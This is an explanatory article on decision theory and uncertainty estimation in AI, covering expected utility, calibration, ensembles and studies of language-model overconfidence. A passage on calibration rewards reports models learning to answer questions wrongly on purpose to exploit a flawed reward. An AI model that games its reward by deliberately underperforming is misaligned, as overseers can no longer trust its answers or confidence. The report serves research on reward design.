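# Uncertainty-aware decision making in AI systems

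## How a probability leads to an action

Uncertainty-aware decision making is the part of artificial intelligence and statistics that studies systems that must act before they know all the facts. Such a system estimates how likely each possible state of the world is, then applies a rule that turns the estimate into an action. The rule comes from decision theory, which mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed for human decisions, mostly between the 1920s and the 1950s. Engineers now apply it to programs that read medical scans and to language models that answer questions or carry out tasks. The probabilities now often come from a neural network whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

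### The parts of a decision

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026), a set of lecture notes for graduate students, builds the problem from four parts. The *state* is what is true but hidden. The *observation* is what the system sees, which depends on the state but only partly reveals it. The *action* is what the system does. The *utility* is a number measuring how good that action is in that state (a *cost* is the same number with the sign reversed). The system never has access to the state, so it can only choose actions based on observations. Its possible actions may include declining to act and passing the case to a person.

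In an invented example, a program reads head CT scans and must either raise an alarm for a brain bleed or leave the scan in the queue. The state is "bleed" or "no bleed", and the observation is the scan. The loss is 1 for a false alarm, 19 for a missed bleed, and 0 for a correct decision.

| | Bleed | No bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 19 | 0 |

The exact ratio is made up, but the imbalance is realistic. A false alarm takes some of a radiologist's attention, whereas a missed bleed can kill. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) cites death rates of up to 40% within 30 days, particularly when diagnosis or treatment comes late.

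The program uses the scan to revise its probability of a bleed, then uses the revised probability to choose an action. The probability before it looks at the scan is the *prior*, and the probability afterward is the *posterior*. To get the posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of seeing this observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

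Tombach and colleagues tested prototype bleed-detection software from Siemens Healthineers on 2,960 head scans from a hospital in Würzburg, of which 314 (10.6%) showed a bleed. The software flagged 294 of those, along with 101 of the 2,646 scans without a bleed. So the probability of a bleed rises from 10.6% to 74% when the software flags a scan (294 of 395) and falls to 0.8% when it doesn't (20 of 2,565).

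The same AI output can imply quite different probabilities, depending on the prior. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of 682 trauma patients, reports bleeding in 38.4% of those with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma. If the Würzburg software had the same error rates in both groups, the chance of a bleed after an unflagged scan would be about 4% for major trauma and 0.7% for minor trauma.

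### The rule

Suppose the posterior probability of a bleed is 10%. Raising the alarm has a loss of 1 if there is no bleed and 0 if there is, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting has a loss of 19 if there is a bleed and 0 if there isn't, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 19 = 1.9. Raising the alarm is therefore the better action, even though there is probably no bleed.

The rule of maximising *expected utility* is to average each action's utility over the possible states, weighting each state by its probability, and choose the action with the highest average. In the example, both actions have an expected loss of 0.95 at a probability of 5%, though different losses would change this threshold. At 3%, the alarm has an expected loss of 0.97 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.57, so the program should wait.

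"No bleed" is the most likely state whether the probability of a bleed is 3% or 10%, but the right action differs. A program that reports only its best guess therefore omits the probability needed to choose between actions.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the natural measure of uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action. By the usual statistical measures, a yes-or-no question is most uncertain at 50%. By this measure, the scan reader is most uncertain at 5%, where even the better action has an expected loss of 0.95. At 50%, it raises the alarm, which has an expected loss of 0.5. Two hospitals that assign different losses to the same errors would rank the same scans differently by uncertainty, and both rankings could be right.

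The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If a missed bleed had a utility of −5 instead of −19, it would still be the worst outcome, but at a 10% probability of a bleed, waiting would have an expected utility of −0.5 and would be better than raising the alarm. But multiplying every utility by ten would not change the decision. Decision theorists measure these sizes by asking people about gambles. Someone who accepts the values in the table should be indifferent between a certain false alarm and a gamble with 18 chances in 19 of a correct decision and one chance in 19 of a missed bleed.

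### Why this rule

Expected utility is the orthodox theory of rational choice, in large part because of two theorems described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that people choose as if maximising expected utility if their preferences among gambles with known probabilities meet four consistency conditions, one of which is that the preferences never run in a circle. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that the probabilities need not be given in advance. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, those preferences are enough to determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities.

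Not everyone accepts the conditions. The best-known objection comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 with a 33% chance, $2,400 with a 66% chance, and nothing with a 1% chance. Both options pay $2,400 in 66% of cases. If that shared payment is removed, the same people often switch, and prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities reproduces both choices, yet many people don't consider them irrational. A hospital that values certainty in this way could not express its preferences in a table like the one above. This is one reason for using risk-averse rules, which guard against bad outcomes instead of averaging over them.

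Another, more practical argument for maximising expected utility is that it is good policy in the long run, because the average result of many similar and independent decisions is overwhelmingly likely to come close to the expected one. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, lists objections to this argument. One is that people choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most, and it isn't clear why facts about endless repetition should bear on a single choice. This objection is much weaker for a scan reader, which faces nearly the same choice thousands of times. A second objection, that decisions may not be independent, does apply to a scan reader. If a badly adjusted scanner spoils every image for a week, the errors occur together, and the average result is less likely to come close to the expected one.

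### Why the posterior is enough

A head scan contains millions of numbers. Simeone shows that a risk-neutral agent, meaning one that aims only to maximize average utility, can reduce them to one probability before deciding and still make an equally good decision.

The agent wants the policy with the highest average utility over all the scans it will meet and all the states behind them. That average splits into two stages: for each possible scan, average over the states given that scan, and then average over scans. What the agent does with one scan has no effect on the utility it gets from another. It can therefore maximise the whole by picking the best action for each scan separately. For a given observation *o*, the score of an action *a* is

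U(a | o) = Σ p(s | o) · u(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states *s*. The utilities u(s, a) are the same whatever the scan looks like. The observation enters only through p(s | o), the posterior. Once the agent has that, it can discard the scan. (Nor does it gain anything by choosing at random between actions, since a mixture of two scores is never higher than the better of the two.)

Suppose one scan is sharp but shows a faint smudge, and another is blurred because the patient moved. If each leaves a 10% chance of a bleed, the system should raise the alarm for both, and the difference between the scans doesn't affect that decision.

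Because of this separation, decision theory can also be applied to a system built around a language model with billions of parameters. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (2026) argues that the mechanism behind the evidence need not be simple or interpretable, because the action is still a choice under uncertainty and costs. That seems right, though the paper also raises the concern that the hard part has just moved to getting a trustworthy posterior out of an opaque system.

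The result also assumes that Simeone's agent acts once, chooses from a fixed list of actions and, in this part of the notes, knows the true probabilities. If the agent can act more than once, the difference between the two scans matters. The hospital can repeat the blurred scan and probably learn something, while repeating the sharp one may only produce the same smudge. The 10% is the same in both cases, but it doesn't show how easily the hospital could improve on it.

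### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric* if it remains however much data one has, and *epistemic* if more data or a better model would remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin is aleatoric, because even the best possible model gives heads and tails equal probability. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give equal probability to the word *kichwa* meaning "head" or "tail", but this uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would show that it means "head".

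Someone who has to bet immediately should treat the two questions alike, which is why some Bayesian statisticians see no need for the distinction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say it starts to matter when the agent can refuse, delay or gather more information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that carry out tasks. The system should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, but if the model lacks a fact, it should look it up or hand the task over. A single confidence score cannot show which of these the system should do.

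A standard formula tries to separate the two in numbers. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty):

total entropy = average entropy within each plausible model + disagreement between the models.

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. A toss of a coin known to be fair has 1 bit of total entropy, all of it aleatoric. A coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails also has 1 bit, because the next toss is still fifty-fifty. But each of the two possible models gives its outcome a probability of 1, so the whole bit comes from disagreement between the models and is epistemic. Looking at the coin once would remove it.

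The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses essentially the second coin to show that published definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The coin's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between plausible models, but almost zero if defined by how many models remain plausible, because only two are left. The two kinds are also hard to measure separately. The paper cites tests on image classifiers in which estimates of the two, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

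Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one is allowed to do. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a second measurement to each case can separate groups that overlapped on the first, removing uncertainty that looked permanent. Similarly, Lin and colleagues classify the uncertainty in a user's vague request as aleatoric because more training would not reveal what this user meant, yet asking the user one question clears it up. It is probably safest to treat "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as shorthand for what this system could do next to reduce its uncertainty, and what that would require.

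### What can still go wrong

The arithmetic of expected utility is easy. The trouble lies around it, and it raises three questions.

First, the probability may be wrong. An action can be optimal given a system's beliefs and still be bad, because, as Bickford Smith and colleagues stress, this optimality is not evidence that the beliefs match reality. If the scan reader assigns a 10% probability of a bleed to each scan in a group where only 2% show one, it will raise alarms with an average loss of 0.98, when waiting would have had an average loss of 0.38.

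To turn a probability into an action, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is, for example whether a missed bleed is as bad as nineteen false alarms or only five. The program may also have better options than raising an alarm or staying silent, such as asking for another scan or calling a radiologist, and its probabilities may be unreliable.

Finally, the person reading the probability has to understand it. A doctor who sees "10% chance of a bleed" on a screen may well find it reassuring, even though 10% is twice the alarm threshold at these costs.

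## How AI systems estimate their own uncertainty

The examples so far took the probability of a bleed as given, but in practice the system has to compute it. Methods for image classifiers examine the network's calculation or repeat it with variations. Another option with language models is to ask them how confident they are.

### Class probabilities

A neural network that sorts images into classes finally computes one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Suppose the scan reader's network computes a score of 1.0 for "bleed" and 3.2 for "no bleed". Raising *e* to these powers gives 2.7 and 24.5, so the probability of a bleed is 2.7 / 27.2, or 10%.

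During training, the usual penalty for each scan is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. A confident mistake therefore receives a much larger penalty than a hesitant one, and over enough scans the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies.

That reasoning applies only to scans like those in the training data. Softmax divides 100% among the listed classes whatever the input, so even a photograph of a knee gets a probability of "bleed". *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites 2020 work on how a common type of network becomes overconfident on inputs far from its training data. The 10% also comes from a single setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Another setting might fit the training scans equally well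 and give 60%.

Language models also use softmax, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of classes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "C" can serve as the confidence in answer C. This probability is a poor measure of confidence if the model reasons in writing first, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once the model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" has a probability close to 1 in the final answer, whether or not C is correct.

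### Many networks instead of one

In principle, Bayes' rule solves the problem of relying on a single setting of the weights. One starts with a prior over all possible settings, updates it on the training data *D*, and averages the predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw,

where *x* is the scan, *y* is the state and *w* is a setting of the weights. Settings that fit the training data better count for more. If the plausible settings disagree about a scan, the epistemic uncertainty is high.

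Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically a separate bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior itself, which is more accurate but takes a lot of computation. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights found by ordinary training. It is often applied only to the network's last layer, in which case it ignores uncertainty about what the earlier layers compute.

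Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is the approximation that requires the least computation. Many networks already switch off random units during training to stop the units from depending too much on each other. Gal and Ghahramani kept switching off random units after training, ran each input through the network many times, and used the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

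According to Gillis and Trappenberg, dropout and the common variational methods tend to understate epistemic uncertainty. Very different settings of the weights can fit the training data about equally well, but these methods explore only settings near one of them. Dropout understates the uncertainty particularly on inputs unlike the training data.

An *ensemble* gets around this by brute force. Engineers train several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points, and average their predictions. The different starts tend to lead to quite different solutions. Here is an invented ensemble of four networks, with each one's probability of a bleed on two scans:

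| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 48% | 51% | 49% | 52% | 50% |
| Scan B | 3% | 97% | 95% | 5% | 50% |

Both averages are 50%, so both scans have a total entropy of 1 bit. For scan A, almost all of that bit is uncertainty within each network, and disagreement between the networks contributes less than 0.01 bits. For scan B, uncertainty within the networks averages only 0.24 bits, and disagreement between them makes up the other 0.76.

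With the alarm threshold at 5%, the system should raise the alarm for both scans, but the hospital could reduce the two uncertainties in different ways. More labelled examples would probably help with scan B, because the training data evidently left open how to read scans like it. They probably wouldn't help with scan A, though a different kind of image might.

Disagreement among the four networks is good evidence that the system lacks knowledge, but agreement is weaker evidence of knowledge because the networks all learned from the same scans and can share a mistake. If every training scan came from one brand of scanner, the networks might all misread scans from another brand in the same way.

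In the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg review, ensembles consistently outperform the approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs, although their advantage shrinks after the individual networks are recalibrated. Their main drawback is compute, since five networks take five times as much to train and run as one. Some versions reduce this by having the members share most of their weights, but the members can then be too similar for the ensemble to help. In one popular design, they made nearly identical predictions.

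### Repeated answers from one model

Training five copies of a large language model is usually too expensive. A common substitute is to ask one model the same question many times. The model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers can vary.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. Seven answers name Canberra and three name Sydney, but all ten use different wording. Counted as strings of text, the answers have an entropy of 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten. To group them by meaning, a second model checks whether the two answers in each pair imply each other. This leaves two groups, with 70% and 30% of the answers. Researchers call the entropy across these groups, here 0.88 bits, *semantic entropy*. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the signals that language-model agents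 use to decide when to call a tool.

The ten answers all come from the same weights, so they don't show how a differently trained model would have answered. If the model has learned something false, it may repeat it every time. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers limited evidence of this. The researchers generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, and GPT-4o got roughly a third of them wrong. When they repeated the test five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time. Some of that stability may come from how much randomness the models' settings allowed. Even so, someone who assumed that stable answers were correct would have missed most of the errors.

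Developers also use confidence scores to choose among sampled answers. For this to work, the score must distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, and Zhang and colleagues describe evidence that methods with good overall calibration are often poor at this. For example, a score could correctly reflect that "What is the capital of Australia?" is a hard question, yet be identical for the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney".

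### Asking the model

P(True), a method from 2022, shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and measures the probability the model assigns to the token "true". This requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Without that access, a user can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in a phrase such as "somewhat high".

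In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared both on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They tested six open-weight models, each in two versions: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the version the developer then trained to follow instructions. They grouped answers with similar confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy within the groups. For Llama 3.1 70B, the P(True) gap was 3 points in the base model and 11 in the instruction-tuned version in its usual chat format. For the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, the gap rose from 2 points to 65.

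Stated percentages had a larger gap than P(True) for every model and version. The test was demanding because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, including the wrong ones. Michael and colleagues asked about the model's preferred answer and found that stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, or slightly better, in the three models they checked. The ranking of the methods therefore seems to depend on which answers the model is asked about.

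### How accurate stated confidence is

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported results on six sets of questions for 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct.

One of the sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. Each question gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much less than the real probability did. The overall 9-point gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and would have been larger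 with a harder mix.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. Their average calibration gap was 4 points, compared with 15 for the chat models.

People, like AI models, are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, though not necessarily to the same degree. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, human participants answered 66% of the questions correctly and estimated that they had answered 70% correctly, while five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points.

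Some newer models do far better than that. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that are almost impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. But five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. These scores don't isolate calibration, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. When the study compared confidence with accuracy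 directly, Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models folders of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, and got 83% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence on 97 of its answers, with an average of 94.5%, and got 95% of those right. This evidence is fairly weak because the test is small and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, which would exaggerate overconfidence. Still, the difference between the two models is large enough to suggest that overconfidence isn't inevitable at this level of ability.

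In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then try to resolve them. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly posed, which left 87 forecasts averaging 61.7%. The model resolved nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have earned a better Brier score.

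The forecasts were still useful for ranking problems. Their AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, was 0.71. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model resolved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to decide whether a problem is worth a month of work.

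The model also chose the problems using its own estimates, which favours problems whose estimates were too high. It might be less overconfident about problems someone else picked.

### What stated confidence responds to

Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities that models gave to the answer letters. They found that this training raised accuracy by about 4 points but widened the calibration gap by 13 points. Putting the question in chat format widened the gap by almost 3 more points.

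Researchers also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model the same answer either in its own earlier message or in the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points respectively.

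In the main experiment, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's message in turn, so most of the answers presented as its own were wrong, and many were presumably ones it would not have chosen. The confidences for the four options should have totaled 100%, but depending on the method, they totaled between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. A tendency to agree with users would have produced higher totals for the user's answers. Pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking about it may be a simple way to reduce this overconfidence.

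*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to commit to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

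If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict very well whether it answers, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that don't reason in writing, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). This is fairly strong evidence against the explanation, as long as token probabilities capture most of the relationship between the model's confidence and correctness. That assumption is doubtful for reasoning models, because their stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

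### Reading internal activity

A *probe* predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal activity rather than its words. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers and record the activity at one layer, a long list of numbers, often just after the model has answered. They then train a simple classifier to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using these numbers, and apply it to new questions. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

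Kumaran's probes of Gemma 4 31B predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later answer or withhold its answer, before it had seen any mention of that choice. They predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66, roughly what he got by combining stated confidence and token probabilities. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports a similar result for six diffusion models, which write code by refining a whole draft instead of adding one token at a time. Probes of these models picked up information about correctness but had no consistent advantage over the models' confidence.

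Probes may also fail on new kinds of questions, because the classifier can learn patterns specific to its training set. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier research in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as recalling facts, but not between very different ones. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one set of trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. The lowest score is only slightly better than chance (0.5), though the models were small, with two to three billion parameters.

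### Training a model to state better numbers

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence during training, but the obvious reward, the Brier score with its sign reversed, can favor wrong answers. This reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. A model with probability *p* of being right does best by stating c = p, which earns −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.21 at p = 0.7. But the model can earn a higher reward of 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

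Adding one point for each right answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with the chance of being right. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that this works only if the confidence term isn't weighted too heavily. If it counts double, a sincere attempt at a question with p = 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, and a deliberate mistake again scores higher. They found that models trained on practical question sets with flawed rewards of this kind learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose.

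## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves out

A forecaster is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen. Write *p* for the forecast and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if there is a bleed and 0 if there isn't. Calibration requires that

E[y | p = v] = v

for every value *v* that the forecaster uses. So of all the scans with a forecast of 20%, 20% must show a bleed.

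Here are two invented programs' forecasts for the same ten scans:

| Scan | Program A | Program B | Bleed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| 6 | 60% | 80% | No |
| 7 | 60% | 80% | No |
| 8 | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| 9 | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| 10 | 60% | 80% | Yes |

On these scans, Program A is perfectly calibrated. Of the five scans it gives a 20% chance of a bleed, one has a bleed, and of the five it gives a 60% chance, three do. Program B divides the scans into the same two groups but is overconfident, because it gives a 10% chance to the group where 20% have bleeds and an 80% chance to the group where 60% do. Ten scans are far too few to judge a real program, so this example assumes the same pattern holds over thousands.

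The Brier score, the average of (p − y)², is 0.200 for Program A and 0.225 for Program B. Program B's forecasts differ from the true frequencies by 0.1 for half the scans and by 0.2 for the other half. The average squared gap, (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025, is the difference between the two scores. Every Brier score is the sum of a penalty for miscalibration and the score the forecaster would earn by reporting the true frequencies instead. The total doesn't show how much comes from each part. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that a large squared error may come from a poor forecaster or from events that are hard to predict.

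### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures only calibration. It is the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency, which is 0 for Program A and 15 percentage points for Program B.

Real forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort them into bins, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the formula

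ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |frequency in bin b − average forecast in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin *b* and *n* is the total.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, Program B's average forecast is 45% and the frequency is 40%, so its ECE falls from 15 points to 5 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Very narrow bins can inflate ECE. If Program A's forecasts differed slightly from scan to scan and each had its own bin, the frequency in every bin would be 0% or 100%, and its ECE would be about 40 points even though it is well calibrated.

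Even the choice between an odd and an even number of bins can change the ECE. Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster that gives just under 50% to events that never happen and just over 50% to events that always do. Its ECE is nearly 50 points with two equal bins, which separate the two groups, but zero with three, which put both groups in the middle bin. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) cites a 2019 proof that for any set of bins, some forecaster's estimated ECE is off by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a worst case, but it is a good reason not to compare ECEs from studies that used different bins. Simeone recommends plotting the cumulative difference between forecasts and outcomes instead, which needs no bins.

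### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. They think this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can reduce its training penalty further only by becoming more confident. In one run, a network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

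The paper's remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The scan reader's scores of 1.0 for "bleed" and 3.2 for "no bleed" gave a 10% probability of a bleed. With *T* = 2, the scores become 0.5 and 1.6, and the probability rises to 25%. With *T* = 0.5, it falls to 1.2%. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty on labelled cases that the network didn't train on.

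Temperature scaling never changes which class is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property. But temperature scaling can change what the scan reader does. At T = 2, a forecast of 3% becomes 15%, which is above the 5% alarm threshold.

With two classes, a temperature either pulls every forecast towards 50% or pushes every forecast away from it. Program B would need a temperature of about 1.6 to turn 10% into 20% but about 3.4 to turn 80% into 60%, so no single temperature can correct both. Platt scaling, an older method that also adds a constant to the score, can correct both. But more flexible methods need more data, and even temperature scaling can go wrong with too little. If the network classifies every held-out case correctly, the best-fitting temperature is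 zero, which makes every forecast 0% or 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 to prevent this.

### Why acting on a calibrated forecast is safe

Suppose someone sees only the forecast and must choose an action. If the forecaster is calibrated, no policy does better on average than treating each forecast as the true probability. The proof is short:

1. A person who sees only the forecast can't tell apart two scans that both have a forecast of 10%. Their policy therefore amounts to choosing one action for each forecast value.
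2. As in the earlier argument about single scans, the person can find the best action for each group separately.
3. Within a group with forecast *q*, calibration means that a share *q* of the scans really show a bleed. The average utility of action *a* in that group is therefore q · u(bleed, a) + (1 − q) · u(no bleed, a).
4. This is exactly the expected utility that the person would calculate from the forecast. The action that looks best on paper is therefore the best for the group, and choosing it in every group gives the best total.

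The argument holds whatever the utilities are, so a cautious hospital and a relaxed one can use the same forecasts with their own thresholds. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) divide the guarantee into two parts. "No surprises" means that the average loss is what the forecasts led the person to expect, and "no regrets" means that no other way of using the forecasts would have made that loss smaller.

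Conversely, if acting on the forecasts is best for every set of utilities, the forecaster must be calibrated. Suppose someone's utility falls with the squared error of the number they report. If events with a forecast of 10% happen 20% of the time, this person would do better to report 20%, so acting on the forecast would not be best for them.

A version of the first promise holds without an endless run of cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) counts a finite set of forecasts as calibrated if they add up to the number of events. Suppose the scan reader leaves 300 scans in the queue, with forecasts that add up to 6, and raises the alarm for 50 others, with forecasts that add up to 20. If there are 6 bleeds in the queue and 20 among the alarms, the 6 missed bleeds and 30 false alarms give a total loss of 6 × 19 + 30 × 1 = 144, as the forecasts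 implied. The total doesn't depend on which scans in each group contain the bleeds, because the stakes are the same within each group. But nobody can confirm the match until the outcomes are known. Before then, one can only argue that forecasts that matched in the past will probably keep matching.

### What a calibrated forecaster can still get wrong

The guarantee compares only policies based on the forecast, and the forecast may contain very little information. A program that reported 10.6%, the overall rate of bleeds, for every scan in the Würzburg study would be perfectly calibrated. At the running example's costs, it would always raise the alarm, at an average cost of 0.89. Reporting 74% for the scans that the actual software flagged and 0.8% for the rest would have reduced the average cost to 0.16. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated on these scans, so the difference in cost comes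 entirely from discrimination, the ability to separate scans with a bleed from scans without one.

A forecaster with good discrimination can be useful even if it is slightly miscalibrated. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%. Another correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and on the rest says 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, but it is at least as good as the first whatever the decision maker's utilities are.

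Calibration is also an average over everyone who receives the same forecast, so it can hide errors in subgroups. Suppose a program gives 1,000 patients' scans a 4% probability of a bleed, and 40 of the scans show one. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 take blood thinners, and 22 of those 100 have a bleed. Of the other 900, 18 have one, or 2%. The program is calibrated, and someone who sees only the 4% should wait every time, for a total loss of 760. Someone who also knew about the blood thinners would raise the alarm for those 100 patients, reducing the total loss to 420.

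*Multicalibration*, introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of a long list of subgroups as well as overall. It would catch this error only if blood thinners were on the list. Each extra subgroup also needs enough data to check its calibration.

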